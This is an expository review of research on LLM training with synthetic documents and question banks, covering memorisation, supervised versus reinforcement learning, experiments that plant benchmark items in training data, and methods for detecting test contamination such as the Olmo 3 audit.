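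The researchers trained Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) on these documents and then gave it a "closed-book" test of 4,609 four-option questions about the articles, which it couldn't consult. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the original articles lowered accuracy, and training on paraphrases helped much less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text. GPT-4 scored only 51.30% on the closed-book test, so the smaller model had evidently learned something from the articles and hadn't just picked up GPT-4's general knowledge.

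Llama without EntiGraph training scored 60.35% when a search system retrieved relevant passages for each question. EntiGraph training alone produced a gain about 80% as large as the gain from retrieval. Combining the two gave 62.60%.

Since the documents contained no practice questions, exam technique is a less likely explanation than it would be for a question bank. But the trained model may have done little generalising of its own. Yang and colleagues explain the results with a simple mathematical model of the process. If one passage relates A to B and another relates B to C, the generator can write a document that relates A to C. They assume that the trained model memorises every relation it reads and infers nothing further. Its accuracy after t synthetic documents is then roughly

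accuracy = p + C(1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations stated in the source, and C is the further share that can eventually be filled in. The missing relations fall into groups, where group k makes up a share μ(k) of them and aₖ is the chance that any one document fills in a given relation from that group. Accuracy climbs quickly while the easy relations are filled in, then slows, and it can never exceed the share of relations that follow from the source.

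This curve fits the measured scores closely. Other explanations could produce a similar curve, but the fit shows that GPT-4 could have made all the inferences, with Llama only memorising them. This may not matter to a developer, as long as the documents cover the conclusions that users will need. *Synthesize-on-Graph* (2025) found a case where they didn't. EntiGraph, which works within one document at a time, gave only limited gains on a test that required combining information from different sources.

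Yang and colleagues also made a small direct comparison with question-answer training. They had the generator turn the articles into 28 million tokens of questions and answers, and training on these raised accuracy very sharply. EntiGraph needed many more tokens to reach a similar level, but the researchers estimated that its documents cost much less in total. The questions and answers cost more than $5,000 at 2024 prices because the generator had to read a long article to produce a few short questions.

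Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, made a fuller comparison on the same articles. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on open questions or on three kinds of synthetic document, including EntiGraph's. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the training material, Llama learned more per token from the questions than from any of the documents, but only if the answers included a short explanation. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, results from the documents improved and largely caught up, while results from the questions hardly changed. Every method levelled off below the 65.3% that Llama reached using retrieval without this training.

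An equal mixture of questions and documents did better than either alone, reaching 67.0% with 700 million tokens. Prompting the generator to write each document with a particular question in mind raised this to 68.2%.

The most useful result for judging question banks came from Han and colleagues, who trained on a mixture of documents about the articles and questions from an unrelated set of medical records. This worked better than training on the documents alone, even though the medical questions contained no information about the articles. Questions about the articles worked better still. So part of a question bank's benefit came from a skill that transferred between subjects, and part from the subject matter.

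Han and colleagues describe the transferable skill as recalling facts through reasoning. Some of it may instead be familiarity with the answer format, because their test asked for a short explanation followed by an answer, much like the answers in the question bank. A third mixture, with medical questions whose answers had a different layout, would have helped to separate recall from familiarity with the format.

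### Whether heavier memorisation does harm

Developers often worry that a model which memorises its training items will do worse on others. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, varied the pressure to memorise while keeping everything else the same. Their models minimised

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss exaggerates differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens, so it heavily penalises the model whenever the right token isn't clearly ahead. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore pushes the model harder towards memorising. At α = 0, the model still memorises as much as it would in ordinary training.

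The researchers tried this with six models, from 82 million to 27 billion parameters, on five multiple-choice benchmarks. They included 50 items from each benchmark repeatedly in the training data and held out 950. Accuracy on the included items rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of about 10 points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the held-out items barely changed. For example, the smallest model's score on a set of easy science questions went from 43.6% to 43.1%.

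Memorising 50 items more strongly thus had no measurable effect on the other 950. The models were old and weak, however, and 50 items may be too few to disturb what a model learns from the rest of its training data. Stronger memorisation did have one side effect. When Zhang and Emami sampled several continuations of the same prompt, their average similarity rose with α from 0.37 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words.

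Other evidence suggests that the harm may show up on tests less similar to the training data. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on mathematics problems. Between three and ten passes through the training data, the model's score on GSM8K, which the data resembled, rose slightly from 75.6% to 76.4%, but its average on six less similar tests fell from 60.2% to 58.1%.

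The largest drop, from 17.9% to 12.0%, was on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Both scores are below chance, so this test probably measured trouble with the answer format. Without this test, the average gap shrinks to about 1.2 points, and longer training gave the better score on one of the remaining five tests.

The model had also become more sensitive to wording. Ruan and colleagues added harmless openings to the GSM8K prompts, such as a sentence about working through the problem together. These openings lowered the average score by about 1.5 points after three passes of training and by 4 points after ten. A developer who looked only at the ordinary GSM8K score would have chosen the version with ten passes.

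### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning experiments so far trained models to imitate given answers. Models trained on the same questions with reinforcement learning, which rewards their own answers, might generalise differently.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can process images. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, with compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule, so unlike O'Brien's model, this one didn't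 have to infer it.

The table gives accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, this is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting point | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
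| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four results, and supervised training lowered all four. But the paper's title is stronger than some of the evidence. On the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3 to 4 points, and the model still failed about 85% of the time under the new rule.

The collapse in navigation scores is also unlikely to reflect a loss of spatial knowledge, because a model choosing at random among a few permitted directions would score well above 1.3%. More likely, the trained model kept answering "north" when only answers like "left" counted. That is a failure to follow the prompt, but the model may still have been able to work out the correct direction.

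Chu and colleagues gave the model some supervised training before reinforcement learning and found that this was necessary to stabilise its output format. They therefore compared two ways of continuing training after the model had learned the output format.

Later work suggests that the gap depends partly on the training data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also studies models that handle images. It accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better but proposes filtering the supervised examples to narrow the gap. It also cites evidence that, in relatively small models, supervised training on a stronger model's answers can match or beat reinforcement learning.

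The OpenThoughts results point the same way. Those models learned by imitating worked solutions and still improved greatly on HMMT, the mathematics competition set aside as a control, so imitation evidently doesn't always end in memorising. OpenThoughts used more than a million solutions to varied problems, whereas Chu and colleagues trained on a single rule at a time, so their model could learn to answer correctly without using the rule in the prompt. That was also true when they used reinforcement learning, so variety can't be the whole explanation. Another possible factor is that reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model already gives, and so may preserve more of its earlier abilities.

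## Experiments that plant test questions in training

When test questions leak into a question bank, a model trained on that bank will probably score higher on the test. The model may be recalling the leaked answers, or it may have become better at this benchmark's kind of question or even at the subject. Researchers can separate these possibilities by deliberately putting some test items into the training data, keeping others out, and seeing which scores rise.

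### Exact and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is a training example that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues found both kinds in the published training data of the model Olmo 3.

One of their examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test item is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. An exercise in Olmo's training data describes the same task at greater length and solves it differently. A search for matching strings of words would probably miss the pair, even though anyone who can do one exercise can do the other.

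Other pairs are less similar. In another MBPP item, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues pair it with an exercise on finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Kadane's algorithm solves both, once the programmer counts each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. It also solves many other problems, so it is a domain concept. When the definition includes pairs this different, it is hard to distinguish leaking a test item from teaching a concept.

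### Training on half of a benchmark

To see how far the effect of duplicates spreads, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, generated the reasoning for the training items.

The first benchmark, MuSR, supplied 250 murder mysteries with two suspects each. A language model wrote each long story from a tree of facts about the case. Spiesberger and colleagues made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing facts that don't affect the solution. The second, ZebraLogic, consists of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. The researchers duplicated these by rewording the clues, shuffling them, or replacing whole categories,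 such as colours with shapes. For the third, MBPP, a model wrote alternative solutions.

The last column of the table shows the control benchmarks, which are TrueDetective (detective puzzles) for MuSR, ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval (also Python problems) for MBPP. A benchmark has only one score where the training data duplicated neither half of it.

| Benchmark and training items | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
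|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MuSR, similar non-duplicates (two sets) | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| ZebraLogic, before training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
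| ZebraLogic, similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP, before training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP, similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the half of the questions the model had practised and the half it had not. Even after training on exact copies, the model did no better on the practised half, as it would have if it had mainly memorised answers. It must therefore have learned something that applies to these mysteries in general.

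Olmo most likely learned a method for solving the mysteries. The stories cover the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, but also include suspicious facts that have no bearing on the solution. Claude's reasoning would show Olmo how to tell them apart. Claude solves 91.6% of the mysteries, and Olmo reached 87.1% after training on exact copies with Claude's reasoning. In a matching run with reasoning from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo reached 82.5%. This compares only two teachers, but Olmo seems to have learned to solve mysteries about as well as its teacher did.

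Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain reached the rest of MuSR but the control score stayed flat. The evidence that the gain spread within MuSR is solid, but the evidence that it went no further is weak, because TrueDetective may be too hard for Olmo to show an improvement and a science quiz is a poor control for logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance.

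### Results that don't fit the pattern

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, exact duplicates raised accuracy on the other half by 6.5 points, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the kind that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Replacing colours with shapes does not change a puzzle's logic, so a model learning to solve such puzzles should still have benefited. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the changes made the style of the puzzles, and of Claude's reasoning about them, too different from the test's. If so, part of the gain from exact duplicates came from matching the test's style.

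This result is hard to interpret for two other reasons. First, Olmo's reinforcement learning data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to the model. Second, further training could itself lower the score. Training on other logic puzzles, mostly much easier ones, cut it from 36.9% to 22.9%. Semantic duplicates may have taught the model something useful while doing similar harm.

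The MBPP results come closest to what a developer would want from a question bank. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the practised half but only 2.4 on the other half, which looks like memorising. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy more evenly, by 8.7 and 7.2 points. They also raised the HumanEval control from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the improvement transferred to a second benchmark and was not shallow generalization.

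The HumanEval gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, treating the two scores as independent, so it could still be due to chance. It could also have nothing to do with duplication, because the prompt for the alternative solutions required a comment above every line of code, which may have taught Olmo to plan each step before writing it. Still, several solutions to the same exercise may well teach more programming than one solution repeated, much as several versions of a biography made its facts easier to retrieve in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

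### Similar items that aren't duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained Olmo on the items in its own training data that were closest in meaning to the test items without duplicating them. These similar items gave no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks. Duplicates share a topic with the test, but if practice with topics such as crimes or Python lists explained the gains from duplicates, the similar items should have raised the scores as much.

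These texts may not have been similar enough, however. The researchers found them with software that converts each text into a long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists align, with 1 as the maximum. For MuSR, the best matches scored only about 0.4, and a manual check found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery. The comparison therefore rules out a benefit from vague resemblance, but it doesn't show that duplicates work better than new murder mysteries would.

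The researchers conclude that duplication, not similarity, produced the gains. That can't be quite right for the unseen half of MuSR, because no training item duplicated anything in it. The training data contained only new questions of the same kind relative to that half, so the gain there could equally have come from training on the test task. Training the model on mysteries with new fact trees and new culprits would help settle this. If that raised the score by the same 20 points, contamination would have played no special part. The researchers generated 250 new mysteries, but used them to test the model rather than train it.

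### A smaller dose

Because a bank made up entirely of duplicates is an extreme case, Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed duplicates into ordinary instruction data. From their search of Olmo's data, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by taking 10,000 ordinary examples and replacing 500 with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A second version used four exact copies of each mystery, and a clean version had neither. The table shows the accuracy of three pretrained models after ten passes through the data.

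| Model and half of MuSR | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B), duplicated half | 49.9% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 (7B), other half | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 (8B), duplicated half | 55.4% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3 (8B), other half | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B), duplicated half | 55.5% | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
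| Qwen3.5 (9B), other half | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On the other half, the models trained with semantic duplicates finished 10 to 11 points ahead of those trained on clean data. Each story has two suspects, so guessing gives about 50%, and all three models started close to that. Training on the clean data, which was ordinary instruction data, raised the two Qwen models by about 8 points and Olmo by about 1. In each model, the duplicates added more than the clean data did.

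The evidence is stronger for the Qwen models than for Olmo. Midway through training, Olmo's two versions scored the same on the other half of the test questions, and part of the final gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The significance tests compare scores item by item, so they don't account for any variation between training runs.

With exact copies, the Qwen models memorised the duplicated half almost perfectly and still improved on the other half. Memorising the answers evidently didn't stop them from learning the method, which agrees with Zhang and Emami's finding that heavier memorisation barely changed held-out scores.

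The rate of duplicates per test item is less realistic than it sounds. The estimate comes from simple programming exercises, which are common in training data, while Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Murder mysteries also made up 5% of the training data, because every mystery needed its own duplicates. In a real question bank, one general exercise on lists might duplicate several test items, so duplicates at the same rate per item would take up less of the bank.

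### Answers that nobody could work out

In all these experiments, a model could reach the right answer by reasoning, so some of the gain might come from skill. Singh (2026) removed that possibility in *LeakScale* by writing 2,048 tasks with arbitrary answers.

A typical task concerns a Python function that keeps only the records whose value reaches some threshold. The model sees the task, a meaningless code and four possible thresholds: 3, 5, 7 and 9. Only a private registry links the code to one of them, so a model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess. Half the tasks were like this, and half were SQL database queries. Singh ran every option beforehand to make sure that only one per task gave fully correct results.

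The experiment used adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapter A learned the registry entries for half the tasks, and adapter B learned those for the other half. Each task therefore has one adapter that has seen its answer and one that hasn't. The effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

τ = (1/n) Σ_f [Y(f, exposed) − Y(f, unexposed)]

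Here n is the number of tasks and f is one of them. Y(f, exposed) is the share of 16 attempts that the exposed adapter got right, and Y(f, unexposed) is the same share for the unexposed adapter. If the exposed adapter got a task right 6 times and the unexposed adapter 4 times, that task would enter the average as 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

Using each task as its own comparison is better than comparing the two halves of a benchmark, because one half might happen to be easier. Both adapters also received the same amount of training, so the difference doesn't reflect the effects of training in general.

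Singh tested each task in its original form, in a paraphrase, and in a version with renamed data fields. The table gives τ in percentage points.

| Model and type of task | Original | Paraphrase | Renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve effects are positive, and none of the 95% intervals includes zero. The unexposed adapters scored about 25% throughout, the score expected from random guessing.

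The gains persisted when the questions were reworded, but this can't be evidence of understanding because the questions contained nothing to understand. All three versions kept the same meaningless code, so a model that had linked the code to the answer could ignore the rest of the question. Any paraphrase test has the same weakness if the paraphrase keeps a distinctive name or number.

The size of the effects says little about contamination elsewhere. Each registry entry appeared 64 times in training, but Singh then ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, and an adapter at full strength might have recalled more. If the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its accuracy would be

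k + (1 − k)/4

which is 0.75k above the guessing rate. Effects of 3.2 and 10.7 points would then correspond to knowing about 4% and 14% of the answers. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each setting, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

An experiment that assigned items this way but used answers a model could derive would be more informative about question banks. With items on Bayes' rule, for example, researchers could compare the adapters on the leaked question, the same question with new numbers, and other questions that require the rule.

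### How many copies it takes

A single leaked copy of a test set may make no difference to a model's score. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about the same as those trained with none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

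These thresholds wouldn't carry over directly to a large model. The largest model tested had only 344 million parameters. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies come to 140 million tokens, equal to a fifth of the smallest model's training run and 2% of the largest's.

The models' loss on the test solutions responded much earlier than their scores. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the equation

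L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ and α are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain however much computing power went into training. For clean data, E was about 3.59. With a single copy of the test in the data, nearly all the models achieved a loss below that figure. On this basis, the researchers calculate that one copy is worth more than an unlimited amount of extra training on clean data. That depends on extrapolating from a handful of tiny models, and the lower loss didn't bring more correct answers. But it does show that a model can retain traces of a test long before they affect its score.

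The contaminated models' advantage disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers and answers, and also when they changed the numbers. No score they report for either version exceeded 0.04%.

The models had different tasks, which helps explain why this result appears to contradict Singh's. Singh's models had to pick one of four options, with an unchanged code as a cue. Schaeffer's had to reproduce an entire solution, and the reworded problem apparently no longer triggered it. They could also do almost no mathematics, so they couldn't work out the answer instead. Olmo could already solve two thirds of the murder mysteries before it trained on any duplicates, so it started with far more relevant ability.

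Reproducing a long solution is difficult because one wrong token can derail it. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, memorised text becomes easier to predict as it goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token at position t is usually close to

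E + A · t^(−α)

with A and α fitted again for each model. If E is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is near zero and α is 1 or less, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is greater than 1, the model becomes certain so quickly that it can recite solutions of almost any length.

Recitation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen 10 copies or fewer, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A one-letter multiple-choice answer gives a model much less chance to go wrong, so fewer leaked copies may be enough to inflate the score.

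Developers who want to fix particular mistakes face a similar question about repetition. In *Contamination Budget*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) limited training to 500 examples drawn from a 500-item test, with repeats allowed. The training sets ranged from every item once to a single item 500 times. They trained nine models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on general exam questions, medical exam questions, addition and anagrams.

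Repeating items raised scores on those items, with diminishing returns, and Mehrbakhsh and colleagues found that harder items needed more repetition. Using more distinct items raised scores on the rest of the test more than repetition did. On the two sets of exam questions, heavy repetition slightly lowered accuracy on items outside the training data. The drop was larger on anagrams, where some models fell below their original scores on a separate set of items. Because the total number of training items, counting repeats, was fixed, more repetition always meant fewer distinct items, so lost variety may explain part of the decline.

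This suggests that drilling a model on a few questions from a medical question bank mostly teaches it those questions. This is compatible with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that repeating examples worked better than using a larger bank, because they repeated thousands of long worked solutions, each with plenty of reasoning to imitate.

### What later training does to a leak

Models usually go through a lot more training after test questions leak into their data. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tracked the effects of a leak through these later stages. They made two versions of each of four pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and continued pretraining each version on 25 billion tokens. They planted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets in the first 2 billion tokens for one version and gave the other clean data.

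The contaminated models' scores rose sharply when the test items appeared in training, then fell back to about the level of the clean models as training continued. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the effect of contamination weaken in a similar way when they trained their models for longer on fresh text.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave both versions the same clean post-training on each benchmark's official training problems, using either supervised training on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. The gap reopened under both methods. The contaminated versions led by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons, and by as much as 4. The planted items apparently had a lasting effect that practice on similar problems brought back.

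These are small differences for tests of this size. The researchers calculate a 95% interval for each gap as

gap ± 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for scores near 50% this comes to almost 4 points either way, enough to include zero for nearly every gap they found. A paired comparison would probably be more precise, because both versions answer the same questions, but the interval also leaves out variation between training runs. The best evidence for the effect is that it pointed the same way in almost every model.

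The contaminated versions' lead extended to the control benchmarks, HumanEval and GSMPlus (a set of altered GSM8K problems), after reinforcement learning but not after supervised training. The lead on the controls was smaller. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning can turn leaked items into more general skill, in line with Chu and colleagues' results on changed rules.

GSMPlus is a doubtful control here because its problems are edited versions of the planted ones, so a model could do better on them by recalling the originals. HumanEval doesn't have this problem, but the lead there could come from the format. The planted items used the same prompt as the final tests. Supervised training gave both the contaminated and uncontaminated versions practice with that prompt, but reinforcement learning used a different layout, so only the contaminated versions had trained on the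 test prompt. The researchers also suspect that the prompt played a part. However, the contaminated versions had no clear lead on the controls before post-training, when they had the same format advantage, which counts against this explanation.

They also report that larger models gained more from the leak on GSM8K alone after supervised training, while reinforcement learning spread larger models' gains more evenly across GSM8K and GSMPlus. They measure this by subtracting the gap on GSMPlus from the gap on GSM8K. This difference is noisier than either gap, and four models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

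Supervised training can also make models forget leaked test solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on MATH's official training problems and measured the loss on the test solutions. The training lowered this loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test, did not change it for those that had seen 10, and raised it for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, however, the same training lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting the solutions they had memorised while getting better at predicting ones they had never seen.

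## Searching training data for test questions

In the planting experiments, the researchers knew which test questions were in the training data. A developer who has gathered millions of examples from the web, other people's datasets and generated question banks has to search for any test questions among them. The usual search compares strings of words and misses most reworded questions. Searching by meaning finds more of them, but it takes more computation and introduces other errors.

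### Matching strings of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To look for a test item, a program lists the item's n-grams and computes for each training document

overlap = (number of the item's n-grams found in the document) / (number of n-grams in the item)

The developer then removes documents whose overlap exceeds some threshold.

The first sentence of the screening item, "A disease affects 1% of the people who come for screening," has 11 words and so four 8-grams. A copy contains all four, an overlap of 100%. The paraphrase "One in every hundred people who come for screening has the disease" gives the same prevalence, but its overlap is zero because the longest run it shares with the original, "people who come for screening", is only five words. A search for 5-grams would match one of seven, or 14%, but it would find the same match in any hospital leaflet that contained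 those five words.

Developers make this trade-off differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing any document that contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-grams. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe, takes about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training example that contains half of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams that gives more weight to rare phrases. The developers removed 88,625 documents as a result, mostly for containing near-exact copies of test items, and they state that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

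### Searching by meaning

The software that found the similar items in the planting experiments compares embeddings, lists of numbers that come out alike for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity between two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² × √Σᵢ vᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The paraphrase about screening would probably score high, but so might a question on a different concept written in the same style. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its models, mentions this bias towards style. NVIDIA's developers also use n-grams because they find copies inside longer texts.

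Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often similar pairs of programming problems were duplicates. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were. The share climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. No threshold would therefore separate the two groups cleanly, because lowering it to catch the many duplicates that a strict one misses also lets in far more pairs that aren't duplicates.

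The number of duplicates found also depends on how many matches the researchers check. Among problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest website, 28% had a duplicate as their closest match in the training data, and 76% had one among their closest 100 matches. Nobody knows how many duplicates the embedding stage missed, because the researchers looked only at the most similar 0.1% of texts.

### Judging the candidates

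Similarity alone can't show whether two problems are duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash judge each shortlisted pair. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs Gemini flagged. To measure Gemini's errors, the researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand. Gemini recognised at least 96% of the exact or reworded duplicates, but it did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 16.5% of such pairs for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and 30.4% for CodeForces. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of any kind of non-duplicate.

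NVIDIA's developers tested their judge on more than 10,000 altered versions of benchmark questions, including paraphrases, translations and cropped copies. It flagged 87.5% of those from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. It flagged only one of a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields.

A judge can assess only the pairs that reach it, so for the search as a whole

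share of duplicates found = share shortlisted × share of those the judge accepts

If the embedding stage shortlisted 80% of the duplicates and the judge accepted 70% of these, the search would find 56%.

### The audit of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text altogether. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one.

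The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because they left 99% of the pretraining data unsearched and the judge misses some duplicates. They are probably right, but false positives could greatly inflate the CodeForces figure, as they can in screening for a rare disease. Each problem had up to 500 candidates, 100 from each of five datasets. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just one candidate in a thousand, about 39% of the problems would have at least one false duplicate. The hand-labelled sample had only 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind, too few to measure an error rate that low.

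Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, and of 70% or more of the larger ones. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Because the copies were exact, the finding doesn't depend on a judge. String matching is good at finding exact copies, so the team's check presumably didn't cover this combination of dataset and benchmark.

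Olmo's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies were the likely cause. The copies may have contributed, but a rise of 4.5 points wouldn't be surprising without them, because the score had already risen by 10 points in the previous stage, where the researchers found none.

The researchers also reproduced several developers' decontamination methods and ran them on the confirmed duplicate pairs. The most effective, OpenAI's search for a shared run of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. The Olmo team's method removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and the method used for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

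The Olmo team had already decontaminated the data, so many of the duplicates that string matching can catch may have been gone before the audit began. On unfiltered data, the same filters would probably remove a larger share.

### How broad a definition

These figures also depend on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues gave the second judge a looser standard than their own definition. The training problem only had to give significant insight into a major part of the test problem. They later had a model sort the confirmed pairs by type, using all 1,150 pairs for CodeForces and a sample of 1,200 for MBPP.

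| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem that covers the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
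| Different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Most people would accept the pairs in the first four rows as the same question. These rows make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Counting only them would leave about 312 CodeForces pairs, so at most two thirds of the problems could have a duplicate. The true share would probably be well below that, because some problems have several duplicates.

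Decontamination still looks poor under this narrower definition. Even if every pair the combined filters removed came from the first four rows, the filters would have caught only about 40% of the pairs in those rows for CodeForces and 2% for MBPP.

The last row matters most for question banks. By that standard, the question about poisonous mushrooms duplicates the one about screening, because Bayes' rule solves both. Any bank that taught the rule through varied examples would then be contaminated by definition. A developer who wants to know whether a model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem has good reason to exclude such matches from training, but they are not evidence that the model has seen the test.

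The MBPP result is partly due to how simple its exercises are. One exercise is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the audit matched it to a short function in another programming language. Any large collection of code would probably include something similar.

### Question banks written by models

A generated question bank can contain test questions even if the developer never puts one in, because the generator may have memorised the test during its own training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some pretrained models reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. If a generator did this while writing a question bank, string matching would catch a verbatim copy but would probably miss a reworded one.

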